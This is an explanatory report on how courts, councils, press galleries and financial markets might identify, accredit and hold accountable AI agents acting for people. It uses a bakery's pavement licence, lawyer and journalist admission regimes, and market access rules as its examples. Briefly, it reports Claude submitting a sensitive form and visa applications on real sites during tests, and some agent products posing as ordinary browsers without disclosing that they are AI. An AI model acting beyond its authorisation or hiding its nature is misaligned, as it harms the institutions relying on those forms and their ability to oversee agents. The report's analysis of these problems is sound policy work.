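# Identity, accreditation and accountability for AI agents in hearings, markets and government processes

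## What it means to admit an AI agent to a public institution

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and act through other systems until it has completed a task someone gave it. People now use agents to shop, book, trade and fill in forms, including forms for courts, tax offices and town councils. Institutions have long controlled who may take part in their business. A court requires advocates to be qualified, an exchange takes orders from its members, and a council accepts some licence applications only from certain kinds of business. An institution admits an agent when it knowingly lets the agent take part as an agent, on stated terms. An agent that gets into an institution's website with its owner's password has not been admitted, because the institution has not agreed to deal with an agent. The court, exchange, legislature or public office that decides whether to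 admit an agent is the *admitting institution*.

### Agents, chatbots and scripts

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. This definition is hard to apply to a particular product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used four checkable tests in selecting 30 products to document. The software had to carry out most of a task without continuous input from the user. It had to pursue a broad goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a browser) on its own from one high-level request. It needed write access to a computer, so that it could change things as well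 as describe them. It also had to handle vague instructions and new tasks.

A plain chatbot has no write access, so it returns text and a person decides whether to paste it into a form. Staufer and colleagues point out that harm from a chatbot usually happens because somebody acts on what it wrote, whereas an agent can cause harm directly.

An ordinary script also acts on other systems, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. If a council moves a button on its website, the script breaks. An agent works out the steps as it goes, so it may find the button in its new place or press a different one. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, add that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. One successful trial run is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for a script.

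The same product can be a chatbot or an agent, depending on its setup. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an agent's tools determine which actions it can take, while its autonomy depends on how it is configured. A chatbot becomes an agent when it is given a browser and a saved password, even if the underlying model stays the same. Researchers define agents differently. The definition in *ASTELD* (2026) covers only systems that keep a memory across interactions and can act without approval at each step. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, also count ordinary consumer chatbots, since most can now search the web.

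### A permit for four tables

Suppose the owner of a bakery in an English town wants to put four tables on the pavement outside. She needs a pavement licence, a permit from the local council to put removable furniture on the public highway. Under the UK government's guidance, *Pavement licences* (2024), her application must identify the premises and the stretch of pavement, state the days and hours of use, describe the furniture, and include any proof of public liability insurance the council requires. Councils add their own requirements. In *Pavement licence*, Bradford Council asks for at least £10 million of cover, a location plan, a detailed layout plan and, if the tables would extend past the shopfront, written permission from the neighbours.

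A bakery owner types one sentence asking an agent to get permission for four tables, Monday to Saturday, until six. The agent reads the council's website, finds the insurance certificate in her email, and sends the shopfront's measurements to a second agent, run by another company, which draws a scaled plan and returns it. The first agent then signs in to the council's portal with the owner's password, uploads the documents, pays the fee (at most £500 for a first application) and submits the application.

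The applicant's one duty outside the portal is to fix a notice to the premises on the day of submission, where passers-by can read it, and keep it there throughout the 14-day public consultation. If the agent submits the application at 11 p.m. and the owner doesn't read its message until morning, she has already missed the deadline, and the council may revoke the licence for that alone. After the consultation, the council has another 14 days to decide. If it does nothing, the licence takes effect by default for two years, so a council that fell behind would be granting licences for plans that no official had looked at.

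Several parties are now involved in one form. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, here the bakery. The *operator* runs the agent. Here that is probably the software company whose subscription the owner pays for, though if she ran the program on her own laptop, she would be both operator and principal. The *developer* built the underlying AI model and is often a separate firm. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The drawing agent has its own operator, which the owner may never have heard of. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. By that definition, the bakery's agent is the user of the drawing agent, but the principal is still the bakery.

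### Five questions about one application

An official who opens this application may reasonably want to know five things: which agent sent it, whom the agent acts for, what it is allowed to do, whether it is competent to do it, and who is accountable if something goes wrong. Good answers to some of these questions don't settle the others. An agent with valid credentials may submit a very poor plan, and a highly competent agent may be acting for an employee whom the bakery dismissed last month.

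**Which agent is this?** The portal records the owner's username and a correct password. *Authentication* means proving that an actor is the one it claims to be. The password authenticates the owner's account, but nothing shows the council that software is doing the typing. The bakery's agent is therefore an *undeclared agent*, one that looks to the service like an ordinary human user. A declared agent would present a *credential*, a checkable statement about an actor, usually protected by a digital signature. The software company might sign one to confirm that it runs this agent. Even then, "this agent" could refer to several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority delegated to it, and thousands of processes can run from one configuration at once.

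Telling agents apart matters most when the number of participants can affect a decision. The council must take account of public comments during the consultation, and a rival café could have its software send forty objections under forty names. That would be a *Sybil attack*, in which one party gains influence by posing as many separate participants.

**For whom does it act?** The owner passes authority to her agent, which passes it on to the drawing agent. This sequence of grants is the *delegation chain*. An agent has no legal personality, as Otsuka and colleagues stress, so its standing has to come from a person or organisation at the top of the chain. They also hold that each handover may narrow the set of permitted actions but must never widen it. The drawing agent needs the measurements of the shopfront, but not the password or the payment card. A council would struggle to check all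 this, because Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use for verifying a chain with more than one handover.

**What may it do?** *Authorisation* is the decision about what an authenticated actor may do, and *scope* is the set of actions that a grant of authority covers, with its limits in money and time. The owner had in mind one application, four tables and a fee of no more than £500. Her password imposes none of these limits. If the same account also handles the bakery's local taxes, the agent can reach those too. The agent acts under two permissions, the owner's and the council's, and either party might want to withdraw its own. *Revocation* means ending a credential or grant before it would have expired. If the agent uses the owner's password, she can revoke its access only by changing the password, which also locks out every employee and program that relies on it. Businesses often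 run agents on borrowed or shared access. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treated agents as having identities of their own.

**Is the agent fit to do the task?** The checks described so far would not catch a bad plan. The government's guidance puts the normal minimum width of a footway at 2 metres, enough for two wheelchair users to pass. If the drawing agent misreads a measurement and leaves 1.2 metres, the plan will still pass every check of signatures and permissions. An institution can catch such errors by inspecting the work, or reduce them by vetting whoever does it. For pavement licences, any eligible food or drink business may apply, and council officials inspect the plan. Courts also vet the lawyers. *Accreditation* is an institution's decision, after checks, to give an actor access that others lack,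 in return for duties. An agent might also be admitted under a *sponsor*, an already accredited person or firm that vouches for another actor and answers for its conduct. For four tables, accreditation is probably more trouble than it is worth, so long as officials have time to read the plans. Given the 14-day default, they may not.

Existing rules make the bakery responsible for the accuracy of its permit application. If the application describes tables for drinks and the bakery sets up a hot-food stall, the council may revoke the licence for a false statement, and the bakery bears the loss even though an agent wrote the description. It is much less clear whether the bakery could recover anything from the software company, the developer or the operator of the drawing agent, or what claim a pedestrian would have after tripping over a badly placed chair. Otsuka and colleagues, writing in April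 2026, found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. Ordinary contract and negligence law presumably still applies, but a claimant would have to show which party or agent failed, and could do so only if somebody had kept records.

### Three ways for AI to be present

The bakery's agent comes from outside the institution. An institution can also deploy its own agent, and a person can use AI beforehand and then deal with the institution alone. People who talk about "AI in the courts" or "AI in government" easily confuse these three cases, which raise different problems.

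If the council ran an agent that checked incoming applications for missing documents, it would be both operator and principal, setting the permissions and keeping the logs. Information Age's *Can you do my tax?* (2026) quotes Jonathon Thorpe, deputy chief executive of Services Australia, the country's welfare and Medicare agency, calling such internal uses "in some ways ... a lot easier". He still wanted to know who would be responsible for deploying the agent. Many official AI tools do less than this. The US government portal America.gov, for example, was a chatbot rather than an agent when it launched in September 2026. It answered questions about benefits and eligibility but could not file applications, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026).

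If an owner has a chatbot draft the description of her tables, then corrects it and files the form herself, the council has no agent to admit. She is the applicant, and the rule on false statements applies to her just as it would if her nephew had written the draft. But there is no sharp line between this case and the bakery's. An owner who lets an agent fill in everything and then clicks "submit" without reading has technically filed in person, and the council would receive the same form as if she had checked it.

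Agents already act in these settings, though how often is hard to tell. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 products they studied advertised work such as forms, orders and bookings. For 21 of the 30 they could find no documented practice of disclosing by default that the product is an AI, and six presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. Some institutions have started to accommodate agents: the American broker Robinhood offers accounts for them, and an Estonian bill addresses agents that deal with the state for citizens. There have also been accidents. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) counts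 20 visa applications that reached a US government site during Anthropic's tests. In the broadest survey, Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand on government services, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources had attributed to AI. In 87% of them AI had made it easy to produce legally sophisticated text, and in almost all cases people did the rest by hand. Agents navigating websites on their own were "not yet evident", so on the stricter definitions most of these cases involve no agent. But the survey is more likely to include cases that officials can notice, such as letters to German social courts that ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues themselves point out that a short web form from an agent can look like anybody else's.

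An outsider's agent is the hard case, and NIST has put it off. Booth and colleagues limited their planned project to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation can see and control what the software reaches, and left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. Thorpe said that in Australia, for citizens, "we don't have the plumbing necessary for agentic identity", though he expects that to change. Until it does, it remains unclear what would have to be in place before a council could let an agent like the bakery's take part under its own name. Courts and exchanges face the same question with far more at stake.

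## How courts, legislatures and public offices decide whom to admit

A council that wanted to admit the bakery's agent could borrow from how other institutions admit people. Five useful examples are the rules for lawyers in US courts, journalists at the White House, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) at the United Nations, lobbyists in the US Congress, and people who represent taxpayers. Their requirements vary widely, from years of qualifying for lawyers to filling in a form for lobbyists.

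| Regime | Checked at entry | Who vouches | Duties that follow | Who can remove the actor, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers (US courts) | Legal education, examination, character | For a single case, usually a member of the local bar | Candour to the court, even against the client's interest | The court, after notice of charges and a hearing |
| Journalists (White House long-term pass) | Regular reporting from the White House, security | A congressional or Supreme Court press gallery | Few written ones | The White House, after fair warning, a chance to reply and written reasons |
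| NGOs (UN consultative status) | Aims, structure, funding, two years' existence | Nobody; a committee of 19 states decides whom to recommend | A report every four years; good conduct by representatives | The UN's Economic and Social Council, after written reasons and a reply |
| Lobbyists (US Congress) | Nothing beyond the registration form | Nobody | Quarterly reports on clients, issues and money | Nobody can bar them; prosecutors can seek penalties |
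| Tax representatives (US) | A law or accountancy licence, or an examination and a tax check | The state body that issued the licence | Diligence; telling clients about errors | The Treasury, after a hearing before an administrative judge |

### Checks at the door

Most American states require a law degree, a pass in the bar examination and a review of the applicant's character, in which examiners look at criminal records, debts and past dishonesty. Successful applicants then swear an oath. The character review tries to predict how applicants will behave, which is much harder to do fairly than testing what they know. New Mexico refused to let Rudolph Schware sit its examination because of old arrests, the use of aliases and past membership of the Communist Party. In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled for Schware and held that an entry requirement must have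 a rational connection with fitness to practise law.

The US Treasury's rules for tax representatives, known as Circular 230, rely on checks that others have already made. A lawyer or certified public accountant in good standing can represent a taxpayer before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) after filing a declaration. Someone with neither licence can become an "enrolled agent" by passing a three-part tax examination, after which the IRS checks whether the applicant's own taxes are in order.

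Circular 230 governs people who represent taxpayers and largely does not cover those who only fill in returns. The IRS tried to extend its licensing to paid preparers, but the federal appeals court in Washington stopped it in *Loving v. IRS* (2014), partly because a preparer has no authority to bind the taxpayer and so does not represent anyone. The same distinction would presumably separate software that completes a tax return from software that argues with the tax office about it, though one product might do both.

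For a long time anyone in Britain could set up as a tax adviser, and there is still no required examination. Under a duty that began to take effect in May 2026, advisers who deal with the tax authority on behalf of clients must register. The authority checks such things as whether they have unpaid tax of their own or convictions for tax offences. These checks mostly test honesty and would not exclude an honest adviser who is bad at tax.

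The United Nations examines organisations instead of individuals. Under resolution 1996/31 of its Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), an NGO seeking "consultative status" must have aims that fit the UN Charter, a headquarters, a democratically adopted constitution and at least two years of existence, and it must disclose its sources of funding. Once admitted, the organisation chooses who carries its badges. An NGO with "general" status can have statements of up to 2,000 words circulated to the Council, while one with "special" status is limited to 500. A word limit is a crude control, but it caps the burden any one participant can put on others, however quickly it writes.

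No official checks whether the people who lobby Congress are competent or honest, though the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms and employers to register within 45 days of taking on the work. Stricter screening would raise problems under the constitutional right to petition the government. It is also less necessary in Congress than in court. A senator can ignore a lobbyist, but a judge has to rely on what advocates say about the facts and the law, and clients can lose their homes or their liberty if their advocates argue badly.

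### Relying on someone else's judgement

Few institutions do all their own vetting. The White House issues a "hard pass", a long-term credential that lets a journalist enter without applying each day. *Robert Sherrill v. H. Stuart Knight* (McGowan, 1977), the leading opinion on the subject, describes how applications were handled in the 1960s and 1970s. The press office asked whether an applicant already had passes for the House and Senate press galleries, lived in the Washington area and needed to report from the White House regularly, which an editor would usually confirm. The Secret Service then ran a security check. The press office relied on the gallery passes to establish that the applicant was a journalist and made no inquiry of its own.

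The D.C. Circuit, which also decided *Loving*, found in *Ateba v. Leavitt* (2025) that the White House had required certification by an outside body for over forty years, apart from one two-year gap. The court upheld the current version, which accepts accreditation by a press gallery of the Supreme Court, the Senate or the House. A president's staff have good reason to leave this decision to others, since they are especially unsuited to deciding which reporters are genuine.

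But the outside body may not be accountable to anyone. Associations of correspondents run the congressional press galleries under authority delegated by Congress. When one association refused to admit the magazine *Consumer Reports*, a trial judge ruled for the magazine, but in 1975 the D.C. Circuit reversed, holding that courts could not hear the dispute. A journalist can therefore challenge the White House for relying on a gallery's refusal and still have no way to challenge the refusal itself.

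Courts use a lighter form of vouching for lawyers from elsewhere. A lawyer can ask for admission *pro hac vice*, meaning for one case only, usually with the support of a member of the local bar who stays involved. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Associated Press v. Budowich* has an ordinary example. On 3 March 2025 a lawyer already acting in the case moved to bring in a colleague, attached the colleague's declaration and paid $100, and the judge agreed the same day. The court could be this quick because it did little new checking. Another jurisdiction had examined the visitor, and someone within the court's reach had asked for the visitor's admission. (Brokers sponsor traders on exchanges in a roughly similar way.)

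Some parties can appear in court only through a lawyer. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), a council of prisoners wanted to sue without paying court fees, under a law that excuses people who swear that they cannot afford them. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that only human beings qualify, partly because an artificial entity cannot take an oath. The Court also relied on the long-settled rule that a corporation may appear in federal court only through licensed counsel, which it said applies equally to other artificial entities. If the bakery were an American company, its owner could not argue its case in federal court unless she was a lawyer, but she could argue it herself if she traded in her own name.

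*Rowland* is about parties that need a representative, and an AI agent would be applying to be the representative, so the case does not settle whether agents can be admitted. It still suggests that federal courts are unlikely to accept them. Those courts require a company to appear through a licensed human lawyer rather than through its own president, even though a company, unlike an AI agent, has legal personality, property and a registered address.

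### Duties owed to the institution

In return for access, a lawyer takes on duties that can conflict with the client's interests. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement to a court and must point out binding legal authority that hurts the client's case if the other side has missed it. A lawyer who learns that a client has given false evidence must correct it, if necessary by telling the court. Judges have relied on similar duties to penalise lawyers who filed citations that AI had made up.

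Tax representatives have weaker duties to the government. Under Circular 230, a representative who discovers an error in a client's past return must tell the client about the error and its consequences, but the client decides whether to tell the IRS. NGOs with general or special status must report on their work every four years. Lobbyists must file reports, but Congress does not ask them to argue against their clients' interests.

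A duty of candour like a lawyer's would be awkward to apply to an agent. The bakery's agent does what the owner asks, but if she told it to describe a 1.2-metre gap as 2 metres, the duty would require it to refuse, and perhaps to alert the council. Developers can train a model to refuse, but the council can't tell from a finished form whether the agent would have. The rule on false statements, which puts the loss on the bakery, at least doesn't require the council to know that.

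### Taking access away

Robert Sherrill, Washington correspondent of *The Nation*, already held congressional gallery credentials when he applied for a White House pass in 1966. The Secret Service rejected him, and when he asked why, its staff replied, "we can't tell you the reasons". In 1972, a Treasury official rejecting a request for records finally mentioned that Sherrill had paid a fine for assault in Florida. The lawsuit revealed two further reasons, an old assault charge in Texas and a claim by the press secretary to Florida's governor that Sherrill was "mentally unbalanced". Sherrill's Florida conviction was for assaulting the press secretary, but because he hadn't been told of the claim, he couldn't point out that it may have been biased.

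McGowan explained that the Constitution did not oblige the White House to open press facilities, and that the president could still choose whom to give interviews. But because the White House had opened its facilities to all genuine Washington journalists, it could not exclude one arbitrarily or for less than compelling reasons. The court required the Secret Service to publish the standard it actually used, tell a rejected applicant the facts against them, allow a reply and give a final decision in writing with reasons. The written reasons let a court check that officials had not relied on undisclosed facts. The trial judge had also wanted "narrow and specific" criteria, but the appeals court accepted a single principle, which was whether the applicant posed a potential physical danger to the president or the president's family serious enough to justify exclusion. The court did not order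 anyone to give Sherrill a pass.

Courts have since applied the same reasoning to passes that reporters already hold. In 2019 a judge found that the White House had probably acted unlawfully in suspending the pass of Brian Karem, *Playboy*'s correspondent, over a brief argument in the Rose Garden, because Karem had no warning that he could lose the pass for such conduct. In March 2026 a judge struck down Pentagon rules on similar grounds. First Amendment Watch's *Press Access* quotes the finding that the policy "fails to provide fair notice" of which routine, lawful reporting could lead to a reporter losing a credential.

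The largest test came that September, when President Trump, complaining of unfavourable coverage, banned CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House and officials revoked some of their journalists' passes. Government lawyers later argued that the coverage threatened national security, but the judge found the standard they described too vague to justify a ban (Boone, 2026, *A White House press ban was lifted this week*). On 24 September the judge ordered the White House to restore access because it had given no fair warning. On 13 October the judge found that the outlets were also likely to win on free speech grounds, calling the ban "unlawful viewpoint discrimination". The government appealed the next day (Katz, 2026, *Trump Admin Appeals Ruling Blocking CNN, MS NOW and Politico White House*).

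These rulings protect the credential itself more than the access it is meant to provide. The press pool is the small rotating group that follows the president into the Oval Office and onto Air Force One. In February 2025 the White House excluded the Associated Press (AP) from the pool because the agency still wrote "Gulf of Mexico" after Trump had renamed it the Gulf of America. A trial judge ordered the AP's return that April, but in June the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the order except for events in the East Room. The majority thought the president could probably select journalists by viewpoint in spaces as restricted as the Oval Office. The ruling was provisional and set no precedent, and the Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing.

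*CNN, MS NOW and Politico ask court to make Trump access order* (Kellman, 2026) reports that the three outlets were still complaining of exclusion from the press pool at the end of October 2026, even though they had won twice. *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the court voted two to one to let stand an interim Pentagon policy requiring reporters to have an escort. An institution that may not cancel a pass can often still restrict the access it gives. Fair rules on revocation would therefore do little for an AI agent if the institution could quietly reduce its access to nothing.

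An actor can also lose access because of what someone else did. The Knight First Amendment Institute summarises a Justice Department opinion that the White House could revoke Soviet correspondents' passes in retaliation for acts of the Soviet government, and had only to give the reporters a written statement that this was the reason.

Professional discipline is slower and more formal. A lawyer facing disbarment gets notice of the charges and a hearing, and the state's highest court usually has the last word. In *In re Ruffalo* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a disbarment because the disciplinary board had added a charge after the lawyer testified. Under Circular 230, an administrative judge hears cases against tax representatives, and the decision can be appealed within the Treasury. A disbarred representative must wait five years before applying for reinstatement, and many states make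 lawyers wait about as long. ECOSOC can suspend an NGO for up to three years or withdraw its status after giving written reasons and considering a reply. Congress cannot expel a lobbyist, but one who breaks the reporting rules gets a notice and 60 days to fix the problem, after which prosecutors can seek a fine of up to $200,000.

On the day the AP sued, a clerk posted a notice on the docket that the lawyer who filed its complaint had not renewed membership of the court's bar and was "not permitted to file". This was the fastest loss of access in any of these cases, and it involved no misconduct. The docket marks the problem as resolved three days later.

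### Using the gate to keep people out

From the 1880s, the congressional press galleries admitted only correspondents who sent news by telegraph to daily newspapers. The rule was meant to keep out lobbyists posing as journalists, but because nearly all Black newspapers were weeklies, it also kept out their correspondents for more than half a century without mentioning race. White journalists, elected by their colleagues, applied the rule.

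Louis Lautier, who reported for an association of Black publishers, sought a congressional press gallery pass in 1947. He also wrote for the *Atlanta Daily World*, one of the few Black dailies, but the journalists' committee refused him because it decided that most of his work was for weeklies. The Senate's Rules Committee overruled it that March. Lautier got in because he could appeal and because one of his papers happened to be a daily. By then, exclusion from the galleries also hurt Black reporters outside Congress, since other Washington institutions treated a gallery pass as proof that someone was a real reporter. Harry McAlpin, the first Black reporter at a presidential press conference, attended in 1944 without a gallery pass.

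Delay can have the same effect as refusal. States on the UN's NGO committee may put written questions to an applicant, and any unanswered question postpones the application to the next session. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about fifteen years for its status, until December 2022, while India kept asking questions. An applicant has no decision to appeal while it waits. The court in *Sherrill* required a final written decision partly to prevent this.

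A rule for agents could exclude people just as quietly. Suppose a council accepted only agents whose operators had paid for an annual security audit. The council would have a respectable reason for the rule, as the galleries did, and large software companies could easily afford the audit. But the rule would exclude a bakery owner who runs a free program on her own laptop and a charity that built a small agent to help people claim benefits.

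### What these regimes take for granted

Bar examiners assume that the person who passed the examination is the one who will appear in court. A lawyer can appear in only one courtroom at a time, so admitting her adds one advocate to the court's workload. Admitting an agent could add ten thousand, because it can be copied. Copying also helps the examiner, since one test could provide evidence about every copy of the same version, while law graduates have to be tested individually. But the result may stop holding when the developer updates the model or the operator gives it a new tool, and the institution might not see either change. Bar admission mostly ignores how lawyers change over a thirty-year career, but an update could change every copy of an agent overnight.

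Discipline works largely because a lawyer has a livelihood to lose. An agent has none, but the people behind it do, so the UN's approach of holding an NGO responsible for its representatives carries over well. An NGO can lose its status for what they do, and a software company that could lose access to every court in a state would have good reason to control its agents. But suspending a popular agent could strand thousands of applicants who had done nothing wrong, whereas suspending one lawyer inconveniences only her clients. The penalty would therefore be harder to impose on a larger company.

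Notice, reply and reasons all take time, and a fast actor can do more harm in that time. A dishonest lawyer might file a few dozen bad documents before anyone complains, but an agent could file thousands while its operator was still drafting a reply, so its access would sometimes have to stop before the hearing. Rules for human representatives already allow this. Circular 230 has an expedited suspension for representatives who have lost their state licence or have certain criminal convictions, and the AP's lawyer could not file until the renewal was sorted out. In each case a simple fact triggers the suspension, so officials don't have to weigh motives. An expired credential or a breached filing limit could likewise trigger an agent's suspension, with the hearing held afterwards.

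A disbarred lawyer cannot return under another name because the bar knows who she is, but an undeclared agent that has been banned can return with a new account. Registration of the kind Congress uses for lobbyists would not prevent this, nor would it prevent a Sybil attack, in which one operator poses as many participants. Returning becomes harder only when an institution ties each agent to a person or company whose identity it has verified, so that a ban applies to that person or company.

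Published standards can also be applied to software agents, and may even work better for them, since an operator can configure an agent to follow a published rule. It is less clear whether anyone would have a *right* to such standards. The agent has no rights of its own. Its principal might, but *Sherrill* rested on press freedom, which does not support a café owner's wish to have software file her forms. If the agent is refused and she can still file by hand, she loses some convenience. Someone who cannot manage the form without help loses something closer to the service itself, so the case for notice and reasons is much stronger.

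Sponsorship looks like the easiest admission practice to reuse for AI agents. It gives the court a single person whom it already knows and can summon, and whose career is at stake. A lawyer who sponsors a visiting colleague can read the colleague's brief before it is filed, but a sponsor can hardly read everything a fast agent sends. Exchanges had to deal with this problem when brokers let customers' trading programs send orders under the broker's own membership.

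## How financial markets admitted automated traders

A stock exchange takes orders only from its members, so everyone else has to trade through one, usually a broker. Each US broker has a market participant identifier, a code the exchange uses to identify which member sent an order. Brokers' staff used to handle customers' orders before they reached the exchange. But by 2010, high-frequency trading, in which programs send orders within milliseconds, made up more than half of US share trading, according to one estimate. Customers who traded this way did not want to wait for a broker's checks.

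Some brokers let these customers send orders under the broker's own code, an arrangement known as sponsored access. If the orders skipped the broker's systems entirely, the access was called "unfiltered" or "naked". The exchange then received orders in the broker's name that nobody at the broker had screened, much as the council receives a form under the bakery owner's username. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010), which regulates US share trading, pointed out that the broker was legally responsible for everything sent under its code, yet some brokers had only the customer's word that the customer had its own controls. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, compared this to "giving your car keys to a friend who doesn't have a license".

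### Limits on every order

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which ended naked access but allowed sponsored access to continue. The rule requires brokers to have controls that reject any order that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.

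Suppose a broker allows a customer's program to send orders of up to $50,000 each, with a total limit of $1 million. The program malfunctions and repeatedly sends orders to buy $40,000 of the same share. Each order is within the size limit, but the 26th would bring the total to $1.04 million, so the broker's system rejects it. A check for duplicate orders might stop the program sooner.

The broker must also limit use of the connection to people and accounts it has approved in advance, and block orders for securities that a customer is barred from trading. Its surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately. Once a year, the broker must review the whole system, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies.

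The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" over all these controls. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), this means the broker must be able to watch the controls directly, and nobody else may adjust them during the trading day. The broker can buy the software from another company, but not from one tied to the customer, and it must investigate the software itself instead of trusting the seller's description. The broker may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final customer better, but remains responsible for them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokers, still examines firms under the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* gives an example of a breach in which a firm let a trading venue set the limits on the firm's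 bond orders without its involvement.

The broker doesn't need to understand a customer's program to apply these limits, so they work equally well on a simple script and on an AI agent. They work because size, price and repetition are good signs of a dangerous order. Public offices have fewer such signs. A council could cap the number of planning applications an agent submits in a day, but the cap would not catch a badly drawn plan. The broker's limits protect the broker and the market more than the customer. An agent could stay within all of them and still lose its owner's savings on a long series of small, foolish trades.

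### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a failure in its own software nearly destroyed Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares. The market access rule had applied to the firm for about a year. The SEC (2013) traced the failure to Knight's router, the software that sent customers' orders to the markets. In 2005 Knight had moved some code inside the router, which broke an old function that the firm no longer meant to use but never removed. In late July 2012 it installed new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme but, according to the SEC's order, a technician missed one of eight servers. When the market opened, orders for the new programme set off the broken function on that server. The function couldn't detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

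Knight's router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The resulting trades involved over 397 million shares and left Knight with positions worth several billion dollars that it had never wanted. In the end the firm lost over $460 million. Its staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the broken function there too.

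Knight had no adequate check at the last point before orders left for the market. A simple comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have shown about 19,000 going out for each one that came in. Knight also had a limit on the firm's total exposure, but had not linked the account accumulating the shares to its automated controls, so nothing stopped the orders when the positions became too large.

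Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. An institution that relies on a person to stop a malfunctioning agent could easily have the same problem, especially if the agent produces many routine messages.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. By then outside investors had rescued the firm with $400 million, and it had merged with a rival. Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent the accident, since it bore the loss. But in its annual review, the firm had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Making a sponsor pay for harm is therefore not enough to ensure good controls, even when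 the sponsor is a large firm with specialist staff.

### Testing and kill functions in the European Union

MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018. It regulates the trading program as well as its orders. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must test a new or substantially changed algorithm away from the live market, and someone designated by senior management must approve its use. The firm must also check that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange's systems. When the algorithm goes live, the firm must start with caps, such as limits on the number of securities it trades, the size of its orders and the number of venues it uses. Firms must also stress-test their systems every year, including with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months.

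A firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. To use it selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Its monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Knight's staff, by contrast, spent 45 minutes trying to work out what was wrong while the orders continued.

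Under the EU's rules, an order record identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and, in a separate entry, the person or algorithm that decided how to carry it out. If a fund manager chooses a share and a program picks the moment to buy it, the record names both. Firms choose their algorithms' identifiers themselves and must use a different one for each set of code or trading strategy. That works reasonably well for conventional programs, but a firm using a language-model agent would have to decide whether a new prompt or an updated model amounts to a new algorithm.

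Europe also kept the idea of a sponsor. As Markets Media's *Market access rule the critical test for compliance* explained before the law took effect, a firm that gives clients direct electronic access must set trading and credit limits for them in advance and monitor what they do. These duties fall on investment firms, not on a private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued a supervisory briefing covering "AI-based algorithmic trading systems". Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* called it the clearest direction so far from EU regulators, but argued that neither ESMA nor the EU's AI Act, which has no separate category for agents, had yet dealt adequately with agentic trading.

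### The dispute over source code

The SEC's market access rule does not cover futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, and in November 2015 it proposed its own rules, Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). The proposal would have required controls at the trading firm, the broker that clears its trades and the exchange. Some firms that traded only their own money would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time.

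The most disputed part concerned the source code of trading programs. Firms would have had to preserve it and let the CFTC or the Justice Department inspect it without a subpoena. Supporters argued that people investigating a market disruption need to know what a program was written to do, and that a firm might otherwise have replaced the version that caused the disruption. Trading firms replied that their code was among their most valuable secrets. Without a subpoena, they would have lost the chance to go to court before handing it over. They also feared that hackers or departing officials could take strategies from a government copy.

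The CFTC offered a compromise in November 2016. The commissioners would have to authorise each demand for code, either with a subpoena or through a "special call", and registration would mostly affect firms trading at least 20,000 contracts a day. Opponents objected that a special call still avoided the subpoena process. In June 2020, under new leadership, the CFTC withdrew the proposal. The majority rejected the wider registration requirement and the approach to source code, and preferred general principles to detailed rules that technology might soon make obsolete. That December the CFTC adopted three principles requiring exchanges to have rules to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to apply controls to orders before they are executed, and to report significant disruptions.

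The dispute would be rather different for a language-model agent, whose source code might be a few hundred lines that pass market data to a model and submit the model's orders. An inspector who read the code would learn little about why the agent traded. To find out, the inspector would need the prompt, the version of the model and a record of the data the agent received. The model would probably belong to another company.

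### India's registered algorithms

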